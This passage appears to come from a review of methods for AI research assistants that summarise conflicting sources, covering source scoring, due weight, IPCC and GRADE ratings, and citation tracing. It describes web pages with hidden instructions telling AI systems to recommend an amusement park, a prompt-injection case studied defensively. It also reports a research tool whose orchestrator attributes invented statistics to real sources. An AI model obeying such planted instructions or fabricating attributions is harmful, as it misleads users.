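Vuong and colleagues report large gains, but on measures that capture little about disagreement. They used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When only single words were counted, the full system scored 55.0 with GPT-4.1 mini on English news, compared with 27.0 for one structured prompt. Adding contrastive relations to the graph-based draft raised its score from 32 to 37. In a separate study, 100 people rated the summaries for grammar, repetition, clarity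 and coherence, but not for whether they preserved conflicting accounts.

The researchers illustrate the benefit with one pair of summaries about Microsoft's purchase of Nokia's phone business. The version with contrastive relations sets Nokia's earlier market share against its decline, but that is a change over time rather than a dispute between sources. It also gets the currency of the price wrong, giving $5.44 billion when the deal was for €5.44 billion. That was about $7.2 billion, the figure given in the version without contrastive relations.

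The comparison with plain prompting is also weak. The structured prompt was written for a single source text. It also asked for a concise summary, but the reference summaries for the news set average 264 words, and short summaries tend to score low on ROUGE. The prompt did ask the model to note conflicting claims, but the study does not measure how often it did so. The full system needs at least seven LLM calls when the graph has two communities, and more if it refines its drafts.

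### Scoring sources by what their agreement reveals

Sources sometimes disagree because some of them are trying to manipulate the answer. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, give the example of a tourist who asks what to do in Paris. Three pages warn of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling AI systems to recommend it. Their method scores each source and leaves low scorers out of the summary. Website owners want to appear in AI answers, so this is meant to give them a reason to report honestly.

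The system randomly divides the sources into two groups. An LLM summarizes each group and splits the summary into single claims. It then checks whether each source in the other group supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. Because the claims used to judge a source come only from the other group, its owner cannot influence them by changing the source's text.

Counting agreement alone would reward sources that agree with everything. The score therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. For a source i, another source j and a claim k, it is

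The score for i and j on claim k starts at 1 if they take the same stance on it and at 0 if they don't. It drops by 1 if i's stance on a second claim matches j's stance on a third.

The system averages this over all claims and all the other sources. Suppose j supports 70% of the claims and contradicts 30%. A source that supports every claim agrees with j on 70% of them, but its stance on one claim also matches j's stance on an unrelated claim 70% of the time, so its score is 0. A source that matches j on every claim agrees 100% of the time, compared with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance on unrelated claims, so its score is 0.42. In the main experiments, a source needed a score of 0.06 to stay in.

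The researchers tested this on about 2,400 questions with one right answer. Each question came with seven documents, most of them written by an LLM for the test. Five gave the right answer, one was deceptive and one contained hidden instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, split the drafts into claims, judged the sources' stances and wrote the summaries.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
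|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| One prompt that asks for majority claims only | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Program that keeps only majority claims | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Scoring and dropping sources | 72.3% | 77.1% |

In another test, four added sources contradicted every claim. A simple majority score favored those four and ranked the document with hidden instructions above the honest documents. The four scored near zero under the researchers' method.

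These are the largest gains of any method here, and they come from questions where the losing side should be left out. Scoring costs about $0.07 per question, which is expensive for a search engine, so Jiang and colleagues suggest scoring only a sample of questions and using the results to build a reputation for each website. A stronger model might resist hidden instructions better and so benefit less from the method.

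When sources genuinely disagree, the same filter can remove a minority position along with its source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources make one claim and one source contradicts it, nothing in their method favours the lone source. A source that adds a point the others don't mention is safer, because the system treats the others as taking no position on it. J's age limit would therefore be more likely to be kept if it added to A and F than if it contradicted them. If H scored too low, however, the report would lose everything in it, including undisputed findings.

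The scoring also assumes that sources reach their conclusions independently. B, C and D agree because they analyse the same survey, and each would raise the others' scores. The researchers recommend removing near-duplicates first, but three differently worded papers based on the same data set would probably not be removed.

Unanimous sources also cause a problem for the filter. If every source supports every claim, agreement is 100% both on the same claim and on unrelated claims, so every source scores 0. An assistant that applied the cut-off rigidly would then discard them all, so it would have to detect this case and switch the filter off.

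### When one prompt does as well

The film and news studies both compared a single prompt with a staged method on several models, and in both the strongest model gained least from the staged method. With GPT-5 on film reviews, the single prompt did at least as well on coverage and contrast. The reviews for an average film total only about 2,000 words, which such a model can easily process at once. GPT-4o gained from the staged method on ten full news articles, but only by three to seven points.

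The wording of the prompt can also close part of the gap, as it did when Cattan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash the type of conflict. In the film study, the plain prompt was only a request for the full range of opinions. A staged method with 30 or more calls should have to outperform a prompt that includes the type of conflict, but the film study, at least, does not include that comparison.

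For a few short documents and a strong model, one well-written prompt is therefore a reasonable choice. The case for separate stages is clearer when the model is small or some sources may have been written to manipulate the answer. Separate stages also help when somebody has to check the result, because an outline shows which positions reached the writer. Without one, a position missing from the finished report could have been lost at any point.

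One compromise that takes little computation is to read each document separately, as the speakers in MoDS do, and group the claim records by position without voting on them. The homework records would produce this outline, which uses the invented details from earlier sections.

| Position | Holders | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework raises results | Authors of A, B, C, D and F | Three bodies of evidence, since B, C and D share a survey | H finds no gain in pupils of the same age as F's |
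| Homework raises results | The education minister, quoted in E | None given | No age group stated |
| Homework does not raise results | Authors of G and H | Two studies | G tested only pupils under ten |
| Homework raises results only for pupils over ten | Authors of J | One study | Arithmetic only, one city |
| No conclusion | Authors of I | One study with 48 pupils | Too small to rule out a gain |

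Filling in the outline takes about one LLM call per document and one more to sort the entries by position. The sorting call can still put a study in the wrong row. But before the model starts writing, a simple program can confirm that all ten letters appear in the outline, and a person can read the five rows in a minute or two.

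## Deciding how much room each position gets

The homework outline has five rows, and the writer must decide how much of the report each row should fill. Readers probably take length, detail and early placement as signs of strong support for a position, so this decision can mislead them even when every sentence is accurate. Encyclopedia editors, climate scientists and medical reviewers have written rules for making it, and AI researchers have proposed one for chatbots.

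### Counting independent evidence

Any rule that gives more room to better supported positions depends on counting that support correctly. The table compares the careless count of the ten homework sources with a count of independent bodies of evidence.

| Count | Gain | No gain | Gain only over ten | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, careless reading | 6 (A to F) | 3 (G, H, I) | 1 (J) | 0 |
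| Independent evidence | 3 (A; B, C and D together; F) | 2 (G, H) | 1 (J) | 1 (I) |

The minister's remark in E adds nothing to the second row, and neither would forty newspapers printing it.

B, C and D share a survey, so any flaw in its sample affects all three. By a standard formula, if the errors of n equally precise studies correlate at ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent studies. With three studies and a correlation of 0.9, that is 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07 independent studies, so the repetition adds little precision. It still has some value, since three teams are less likely than one to make the same arithmetical mistake.

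Papers that share data often have different titles, so the assistant should compare the data set's name, the years, the place and the number of participants. It should also check whether one source is a review of others. If the search had turned up a review of A and F, counting it as a fourth study would have counted A and F twice.

### Wikipedia and prominence in published sources

Wikipedia's editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not among editors or the general public. They call this principle due weight. Wikipedia's no original research policy includes a test from co-founder Jimmy Wales. If most experts hold a view, an editor can easily support it from standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, an editor can easily name prominent supporters. A view with extremely few supporters doesn't belong on Wikipedia, even if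 it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

The editors also have rules for wording. A sentence that reports an opinion must name who holds it, which the broadcasters' toolkit also recommends. "Many people think" is too vague because it leaves out who they are and how many. An undisputed fact should have no attribution, because "according to astronomers, the Moon orbits the Earth" makes the fact sound like one opinion among several.

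Correct attribution does not prevent false balance. A sentence that sets one historian of the Holocaust against one denier may quote both correctly and still make the denier's fringe claim look as credible as the historian's. The editor has to add that historians overwhelmingly reject the claim, or leave the denier out.

The main advantage of due weight is that writers need little subject expertise to apply it. An editor who knows nothing about education research can look up how textbooks and review articles treat homework, and another editor can repeat the check. This also suits an AI assistant, because a person can audit its answer without redoing the research.

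Its main weakness is that prominence can differ from the strength of the evidence. New findings start with few supporters, and a finding reported in three papers on the same survey looks more prominent than one reported in a single paper. Wikipedia reduces this problem by telling editors to rely mainly on secondary sources, such as review articles, whose authors have already weighed the studies. None of the ten homework sources is such a review, so J might fail Wales's test even though its finding could matter most to the parent.

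### When a writer may combine sources

Wikipedia's editors may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither states. The policy's example pairs the United Nations' aim of keeping peace with the number of wars since its founding. Writing "but there have been 160 wars" implies that the UN has failed, while "and there have been only 160 wars" implies that it has succeeded. Even if reliable sources support both facts, the implied conclusion is the editor's own.

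For the homework report, the rule would prevent some bad inferences and some good ones. It would help the parent to know that studies G and J can both be right, but a Wikipedia editor could not say so if neither study mentions the other. The editor could still do simple arithmetic under the policy, but should not compare statistics from studies that used different methods.

Medical reviewers do combine studies into new conclusions, but they state their methods first. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews, want authors to describe their synthesis methods in the protocol, the plan written before the review starts. An AI assistant usually has neither a protocol nor expert authors, so there is reason to keep it closer to Wikipedia's rule. A workable compromise is to let it combine sources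 if it labels the result as its own inference, for example: "G and J may both be right, because G tested only younger pupils; neither study makes this comparison."

### The IPCC's scales of evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a vocabulary for rating how well a finding is supported. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set it out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the Sixth Assessment Report used it too.

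Each chapter team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several consistent, independent lines of good evidence count as the strongest. The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust, agreement is high, or both, the team normally also states a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports only the two ratings.

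When there is enough information, authors can instead give a probability, using fixed terms such as "very likely" for 90 to 100% and "likely" for 66 to 100%. They may state a finding as plain fact if the evidence is overwhelming. They also write a "traceable account" for every key finding, which explains how they judged the evidence and agreement.

In the age split from the belief-merging example, four bodies of evidence show a gain for older pupils and one shows none. For younger pupils, three show a gain and three show none. A reviewer might describe the case for a gain as "medium evidence, medium agreement" in the older group and "medium evidence, low agreement" in the younger one. These labels are shorter than a list of studies and still show the age difference.

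Keeping the two ratings separate also shows why a finding is uncertain. Two small studies that agree and ten good studies that conflict might both lead to a cautious sentence, but readers should expect different things from further research in each case. The second case also has opposing positions to report.

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask author teams to decide early where to describe a range of views and where to write a collective one. They also warn that groups tend to converge on an opinion and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that all members write down their own assessment before the discussion. A research tool with several agents could do the same by having each agent rate the evidence in a separate session before any agent sees another's rating. Agents built on the same model may still share its biases.

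The first problem is that the ratings depend on who assigns them. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of the IPCC's special reports, describes criticism that the scales were applied inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between them remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that the confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. A traceable account lets readers see the judgement, but another team could still reach a different one.

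The scales can also narrow what gets into the report. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's language, argues that requiring a rating for every key finding pushes aside knowledge that is hard to rate, such as small anthropological studies, interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge. If some of these sources hold a minority position, the rating requirement can exclude it before anyone discusses how much space it deserves.

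Government delegates have also used the language as a bargaining tool. When governments approved the summary of a major IPCC report in 2021, Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" and accepted a compromise that referred to warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land. Germany's delegation, by contrast, asked why some statements had uncertainty terms at all. A user could put similar pressure on an assistant by asking it to hedge one side and state the other as fact.

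### Why counting studies misleads

Three to two for a gain is a better count than six to three, but it doesn't settle whether there is a gain. McKenzie and Brennan call it unacceptable to synthesise evidence by counting statistically significant results. A result is significant if data like it would be unlikely without a real effect, and a large study can get a significant result where a small study of the same effect would not.

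*Why vote-counting is bad* gives the example of three studies that estimated nearly the same effect, between −0.3 and −0.4. Only the largest study reached significance, so a vote count records one study with an effect and two without, even though one of the nonsignificant studies estimated a larger effect than the significant one.

Studies F and I could differ in the same way. Suppose Study F estimates that homework adds 3 points on a 100-point test, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5. Study I, with 48 pupils, estimates a gain of 4 points, with an interval from −4 to 12. Someone counting significant results would count Study I as finding no gain, although its estimate is higher than Study F's.

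Medical reviewers usually combine the estimates instead, in what they call a meta-analysis. In its simplest form, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how much chance could have shifted the estimate. The combined estimate is

Σ(weight × estimate) / Σ weight.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the standard error is about 1.02 for F and 4.08 for I. Their weights are then 0.96 and 0.06, which gives a combined gain of 3.1 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Study I has little influence on this result, but it slightly strengthens the case for a gain.

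Counting how many studies found an effect can become less reliable as more studies are added. Suppose homework helps, but every study is so small that it has only a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. With ten studies, the chance that most find one is 17%. With fifty, it is about 6%. An assistant that went with the majority would therefore be more likely to get the answer wrong after a more thorough search.

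When reviewers cannot combine the numbers, Cochrane accepts counting the direction of each estimate instead, whether or not it is significant. F and I would then both point towards a gain. This avoids the worst error but does not show the size of the effect.

A meta-analysis can also hide differences between groups. If homework adds 6 points for pupils over ten and nothing for younger ones, a pool with equal numbers of both gives an average of 3 points, which describes neither group. The reviewer has to notice that the effect differs by age and analyse the groups separately.

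### GRADE and the quality of the evidence

GRADE, which Cochrane's reviewers use, rates how certain a body of evidence is for one outcome, such as test scores in older pupils. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, there are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers consider five possible problems:

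- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how the researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency between the results
- indirectness, for example if the studies tested other people or outcomes than the ones in question
- imprecision, usually because of small samples
- publication bias, which arises when unwelcome results remain unpublished

Evidence from randomized trials normally starts with a high rating, which reviewers lower for each serious problem. Evidence from other kinds of studies usually starts lower, but reviewers can raise its rating for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

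Suppose that F, G and H assigned classes to homework at random. In A, J and the survey, teachers chose who got homework, so the pupils with homework may have had other advantages. For older pupils, a reviewer could rate the evidence from F and H as high at first, lower the rating one level because the two disagree, and lower it another if the combined interval includes both no gain and a useful one. The rating would then be low, and the report would read "homework may raise test scores in pupils over ten".

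Under GRADE, an extra weak study does not make a claim look better supported. GRADE also requires the reviewer to give a reason for each step, whereas a reviewer can write "reliable" without giving one. But the single rating combines disagreement with every other weakness. "Low certainty" could mean that H contradicts F or that both had few pupils, so a synthesis that gives the rating should also give the reason.

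GRADE also applies to only some of the questions people ask. It can rate the evidence on whether homework raises scores, but it can't determine how much family time a gain of 3 points is worth. Ranking positions on that question by the certainty of their evidence would favour whichever value happened to be supported by more trials.

Recent guidance on AI leaves all of these judgements with people. In a 2025 joint statement, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support evidence syntheses said that authors who use AI remain responsible for their synthesis, must not let AI compromise the rigour of their methods, and should report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. Deciding that a study deserves half a paragraph is such a judgement. A tool could comply by proposing a rating, with reasons, for a named person to accept or change.

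### Overton pluralism and the range of reasonable answers

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues described several ways for an AI model to reflect different people's views. One is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. In this approach, the model presents all the reasonable answers instead of choosing one. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

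This works best for questions about values. If the parent asks whether primary schools should set homework at all, one answer may stress practice and good habits, another play and sleep, and a third fairness to children who have no quiet place to study. Test scores can't show which of these concerns matters most. A model that gave the same answer to millions of parents could also influence public opinion in a way that one newspaper column can't.

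The hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable. Large parts of a population can believe something false, and under the second half of the definition that belief would count as reasonable unless the evidence had already settled the question. Listing the answers also doesn't show the reader how well supported each one is. An answer that gave equal paragraphs to "homework raises scores", "homework makes no difference" and "homework lowers scores" could cover the whole window and still create false balance, because the search found no support for the last claim.

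Overton pluralism is therefore more useful for deciding which positions to include than for deciding how much room each one gets. It protects minority positions more firmly than due weight does, but it has a greater risk of including bad ones.

### Three rules for the homework report

The norms suggest three simple rules for dividing space among positions: equally, by support, or by quality of evidence. The table divides 600 words among the three positions under each rule. Study I and the minister's remark each get one sentence outside this total.

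| Rule | Gain | No gain | Gain only over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Support, counting documents | 360 | 180 | 60 |
| Support, counting independent evidence | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Quality, with half weight for studies without random assignment | 267 | 267 | 67 |

Giving each position equal space is easy and ensures that none disappears. It suits the question of whether schools should set homework. On the question of how homework affects test scores, it gives one study in one city as much space as three bodies of evidence. The shares also depend on how the writer divides the positions. Splitting "no gain" into "no gain in arithmetic" and "no gain in reading" would raise its share from a third to a half.

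Allocating space by support reflects the literature, and correcting for shared data moves 60 words away from "gain" and gives 40 of them to J. But this method still treats F, where classes were assigned homework at random, the same as A, where teachers chose.

Allocating space by quality corrects that, but the weights are arbitrary. If studies without random assignment get a quarter of the weight instead of half, the shares become 240, 320 and 40 words. "No gain" then gets the most space, although no study has changed. The rule also nearly removes J because of a weakness in its design, leaving little room to explain the one idea that could reconcile the other studies.

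Organising the report by age avoids much of this difficulty. The writer covers pupils over ten in one part and younger pupils in another, and within each part uses the quality of the evidence to decide which result comes first and how firmly to word it. The part on younger pupils could begin with G and H, the two randomised studies that found no gain, followed by F, the one that found a gain, and then the weaker studies on each side. The report no longer needs to treat J as a third position, because J's finding is the reason for dividing the report by age.

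### One consensus figure for superconductivity

Instead of dividing space among positions, a tool might report a single figure, such as "70% of studies support a gain". *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test whether such a figure can be right. It focuses on superconductivity, in which some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations in the crystal cause electrons to pair, a mechanism called electron–phonon coupling. Physicists still disagree about what pairs electrons in several families of materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures.

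Cheng and colleagues began with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth of each year, about 17,900 papers. A program grouped the topics of the abstracts, and experts refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. An LLM, guided by 25 expert-chosen examples, then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) on every mechanism. Only 5,446 papers scored above zero on any mechanism. These papers supported 1.79 mechanisms on average, so a single paper often supported more than one.

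The preferred mechanism varied strongly between material families. Across the whole collection, the most common were electron–phonon coupling, fluctuations in the magnetic order of the electrons, and direct interactions between electrons. Papers on cuprates, a family of copper-based materials, made up the largest group, so a single figure for the field would partly reflect how much physicists have written about cuprates. Cheng and colleagues therefore analysed each family separately.

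The balance also changed over time. Electron–phonon coupling dominated until the discovery of the cuprates in the late 1980s, after which support spread to magnetic and other mechanisms. In the early 2000s, the discovery that magnesium diboride superconducts strengthened the case for electron–phonon coupling again, and later that decade iron-based materials did the same for magnetic mechanisms. An assistant that counted papers from all seven decades would mix opinions physicists held before they knew about the cuprates with opinions they formed because of them.

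Weighting the papers changes the result further. Cheng and colleagues multiplied each paper's score by its citations and by a factor that falls with the age of its research techniques, e^(−0.05 × age), averaged over the techniques it used. Suppose two papers have equal scores, but the first has 1,000 citations and uses a technique from 1986, while the second has 100 citations and uses one from 2016. In 2026 their weights are about 135 and 61, so the first counts more than twice as much. With 0.1 in place of 0.05, the weights would be about 18 and 37, and the second would count about twice as much.

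After this reweighting, support rose for a mechanism involving waves of electric charge in cuprates and fell for electron–phonon coupling in pure elements such as lead. Cheng and colleagues see such shifts as a sign that reinterpretations are emerging. A simpler explanation for the elements may be that they are the textbook case of electron–phonon coupling. Physicists have less reason to publish new papers on a settled question, so a formula that favors new techniques may give that mechanism too little weight.

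The extraction seems fairly stable. On 50 randomly chosen papers, rewording the instructions or the abstracts changed the scores little, and the largest differences appeared between models. However, all five models came from OpenAI, and stable answers can be wrong in the same way each time. The method also can't fully separate findings from interpretations, or supporting citations from critical ones.

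So a single figure can be right only for a narrow question, such as "what share of highly cited papers on cuprates from the 2010s supported magnetic pairing?" Even then it measures only what physicists wrote, and Cheng and colleagues stress that frequency in the literature doesn't decide which theory is true. They add that even they would struggle to agree fully with one another. For a synthesis, their breakdown by material and decade is more useful than any total, just as the homework result is clearer when split by age.

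### Whose view counts

A position's share of support depends on who is counted. Wikipedia's editors count people who write reliable publications. Under Overton pluralism, the general public also counts. Cheng and colleagues counted only people who had written highly cited papers, so a mechanism that few physicists cite had little chance of showing up, even if its defenders had good arguments.

The question should determine whose views are included. For "does homework raise test scores?", the relevant views are those of people who have measured the effect or carefully reviewed the measurements. For "should schools set homework?", the views of parents, pupils and teachers matter because they bear the burden, and a survey would be better evidence of those views than a few quoted remarks. An education minister is a weak authority on test scores but the obvious source on what the government plans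 to require.

This can exclude too much if the assistant treats only academic papers as evidence. Teachers who watch pupils struggle with unclear tasks know something about why homework fails, even if they have never run a trial. The report can include their accounts alongside the trials to help explain a result, without counting them for or against it.

### When to leave a minority out

Leaving a position out is reasonable if its holders have no evidence, if their claim concerns a different question, or if better evidence has clearly refuted it. Having few supporters is a weaker reason. The blog that wrongly claims J tested teenagers can be left out, because anyone can check J's methods. J has to stay, because its age limit could change what a parent does and no other study has refuted it.

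The consequences of being wrong matter too. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to report unlikely outcomes that would do great or irreversible harm. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report noted that it had left possible rapid flow of the polar ice sheets out of its assessment. According to the chapter on IPCC language, a levee for the middle of the sea-level projections is very different from one for the upper end. Noting an omission does not help much when the missing part determines how high to build the levee.

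For less serious omissions, a note is usually enough. The homework report can include one sentence stating that a search found no study reporting lower scores. The answer would then give about 250 words each to older and younger pupils, and the rest to study I, the minister's remark and the limits of the evidence. If the parent had mentioned that the child is seven, most of the answer would need to cover younger pupils, with a sentence or two on what may change after age ten.

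## Writing the text and tying each claim to its source

Once the records are grouped by position, an agent turns them into sentences. It has to decide whether to name who holds each claim, how many claims one citation covers, when to attach the citations, and how to mark its own conclusions.

### Naming the holder or only linking

When a sentence names who made a claim, readers don't have to open a numbered link to find out. The table gives four ways to report the minister's remark from the homework example, with E standing for the link.

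| Form | Sentence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Link only | Homework raises results (E). | Reads as an established fact |
| Publisher named | According to the newspaper, homework raises results (E). | Credits the wrong holder |
| Holder named | The education minister says homework raises results (E). | Hides that the minister gave no evidence |
| Holder and basis named | The education minister says homework raises results, but gives no evidence (E). | Needs 11 words instead of 3 |

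Using the last form for every claim would make a text tiring to read. It is worth the extra words when the claim is an opinion or interpretation, when another source contradicts it, or when it rests on a single study. A link is enough for an undisputed detail, such as the number of pupils in study J.

### How many claims one citation covers

Suppose a paragraph makes six claims and lists four sources at the end. A reader checking it may have to compare every claim with every source, which takes 24 comparisons. If each claim has its own citation, six are enough.

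Grouping citations at the end of a sentence can hide which source supports which claim. "One trial found a gain and another found none (F, H)" doesn't show which trial found what, but "One trial found a gain (F) and another found none (H)" does. Other claims depend on several sources together. "Two papers analyse the same survey" needs both B and C, because the papers may not mention each other.

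Deep research tools typically cite by sentence, but Hirsch and colleagues note that the tools often leave some sentences without a citation. To check the reports, the researchers first had to use an LLM to infer which citation belonged to which sentence, and human readers have to guess this too.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

An LLM can write the text and its citations in one pass, or write the text first and add the citations afterward. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes the first method as more efficient but dependent on the model following the citation format in its instructions. The second method works with models that have had no special training, but takes more computation.

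Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four sets of test questions in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. Coverage here means the share of expected citations that the answer contains, not position coverage. Correctness combines how many of the answer's citations are right with how many of the right ones it found.

| Test set | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
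|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on every dataset, though the difference was tiny on scientific papers. Coverage traded off against correctness only on FEVER, where citing while writing produced few citations but nearly all of them were right. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work, and citing while writing when each claim needs very precise support. Two library experts who rated samples of the answers also preferred citing afterwards, judging every claim supported in 78% of those answers, compared with 69% of the answers cited during writing.

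The FEVER figures don't fit Saxena and colleagues' definitions. A method that produced only 27% of the expected citations could score at most about 43% on correctness as they define it, so the 94% must come from a different way of counting. Nearly all the methods also ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

On ALCE, the method that cited afterwards also searched for evidence repeatedly and verified each citation, so this extra checking, rather than the timing, may explain much of its lead. In some tests, giving the model retrieved documents mattered more than the timing of citations. On FEVER, retrieved documents raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing.

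Adding citations after the text is written can make an opinion look like a research finding. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that Gemini, and GPT-4 combined with a Google tool, most often erred by choosing a source that resembled the sentence without supporting it. Suppose a draft says "Homework raises results" because the writer read the minister's remark. A second step that looks for a matching source could easily pick study A, which does report a gain. The citation would be accurate, but an unsupported opinion would now be credited to research.

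*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* also found that most of the sentences without adequate support had no citation, perhaps because the systems looked for one source that supported the whole sentence. The computation needed to search for combinations of sources grows quickly. Ten sources form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each sentence could depend on any of them.

The same work suggests a third way, choosing the source quotations first and writing each sentence from them. The claim records already contain these quotations, so the writer can copy a record's identifier into each sentence while writing it. A second pass can then check the citations rather than search for them. Copying the identifier preserves the link between a sentence and the source it came from, whereas a search afterwards can only find a likely source.

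### Which agent makes the mistakes

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in finished reports back to the agents that had introduced them. Their method starts from a sentence that needs a citation but whose citations don't support it. An LLM judge looks through everything the last agent had received and tests for four errors:

- Hallucination: nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence.
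- Reliance on uncited input: the input supports the sentence, but only in passages that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had citations and the agent dropped them all.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

If the agent made none of these errors, the judge moves to the agent that supplied the supporting passage and repeats the tests. The table gives the results for 20 research questions. The first column of figures shows what share of the claims that needed a citation had adequate support, and the other columns show where the errors began.

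| Tool | Claims with adequate support | Planner | Searcher | Researcher | Writing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 0% | 0.4% | 14.8% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | No separate planner | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | No separate planner | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In AI-Q and TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator does the writing. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts one chapter at a time. The reporter introduced 47.4% of the errors and the orchestrator 52.6%.

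These shares probably overstate the writer's role in the errors. The tracing starts with the last agent and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of its own sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. The judge also matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

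The method examines only sentences in the report, so it can't detect a position that the plan left out. The planner's zero therefore doesn't show that planning is harmless.

The kind of error differed by tool. Most of AI-Q's errors involved lost or incomplete citations, and about 31% were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes, which readers can't open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open-weight model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and its orchestrator often attributed invented, precise statistics to real sources. Better record-keeping could fix most of the first two tools' errors, but TrajectoryKit probably needs a stronger model.

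Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets from the cited pages. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to nearly 70%. Citation accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. The overall quality score didn't change significantly. The standard errors for supported claims were three to four points, so the five-point gains could partly be chance.

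Passing on snippets is the more promising change for preserving viewpoints, because it removes one round of paraphrasing. The instruction to avoid uncited information could backfire if the orchestrator drops a minority position only because the researcher left out the citation.

### Making every claim traceable

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research reports have become easy to generate but not to check. They call for claim-level auditability, meaning a reviewer can verify each claim with much less effort than it took to produce the report, using only the report, its sources and a stored record of how they connect.

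That record is a graph whose nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports", "contradicts" or "refines". Each reasoning step records which model made it and whether it is a deduction, a generalisation or a synthesis of several sources. The assistant's own conclusions therefore never look like claims from a source. In the homework graph, the idea that G and J can both be right would be a reasoning step between the two studies and the claim in the text.

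Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, which is essentially citation accuracy.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of the conflicts between sources that the text reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

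Their example asks whether letting a model look up documents improves its factual accuracy. Given four sources, one system makes three claims, including that the method is the preferred choice for all factual tasks. A reader can trace only one of the three claims, one citation in four is valid, and the text mentions neither of two contradictions. In the second version, which stores its reasoning steps, a reader can trace every claim, every citation is valid, and the text mentions every contradiction. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often a real system would improve.

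Contradiction transparency comes closer than any citation measure to detecting flattening, but the score depends on how conflicts are counted. Study H contradicts A, B, C, D and F, which makes five pairs of sources. Three of those pairs involve the same survey, so there are only three separate conflicts. A text that reports only H's conflict with F would score 1 out of 5 if pairs are counted and 1 out of 3 if separate conflicts are counted.

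Rasheed and colleagues defend such graphs against the objections that they take time and money and that ordinary logs already record what an agent did. They reply that a log shows which pages an agent opened but not why it preferred one result to another, and that computers can check a graph in milliseconds per claim. That speed seems plausible for finding a missing link, but judging whether a passage supports a claim still takes a model or a person.

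Their argument that similarity search itself smooths disagreements away is less convincing. The search returns papers for and against a treatment without distinguishing them, but the writing model then reads the text of both. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually presented a dispute properly when told in the prompt that there was one.

### Supporting, opposing and limiting evidence

*ScholarStack* (ScholarSeed AI Team, 2026) describes an Alibaba system that uses typed links for conclusions drawn across papers. It first splits each paper into separate statements with their study conditions and source sentences, much like the claim records. An LLM then combines these into a "scoped synthesis". Its account states the conclusion, its scope lists the topic, conditions and studies covered, and its basis lists the evidence. The system marks each item in the basis as supporting, opposing or limiting.

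The homework studies could produce this invented entry:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Account | Homework raises test scores in primary school |
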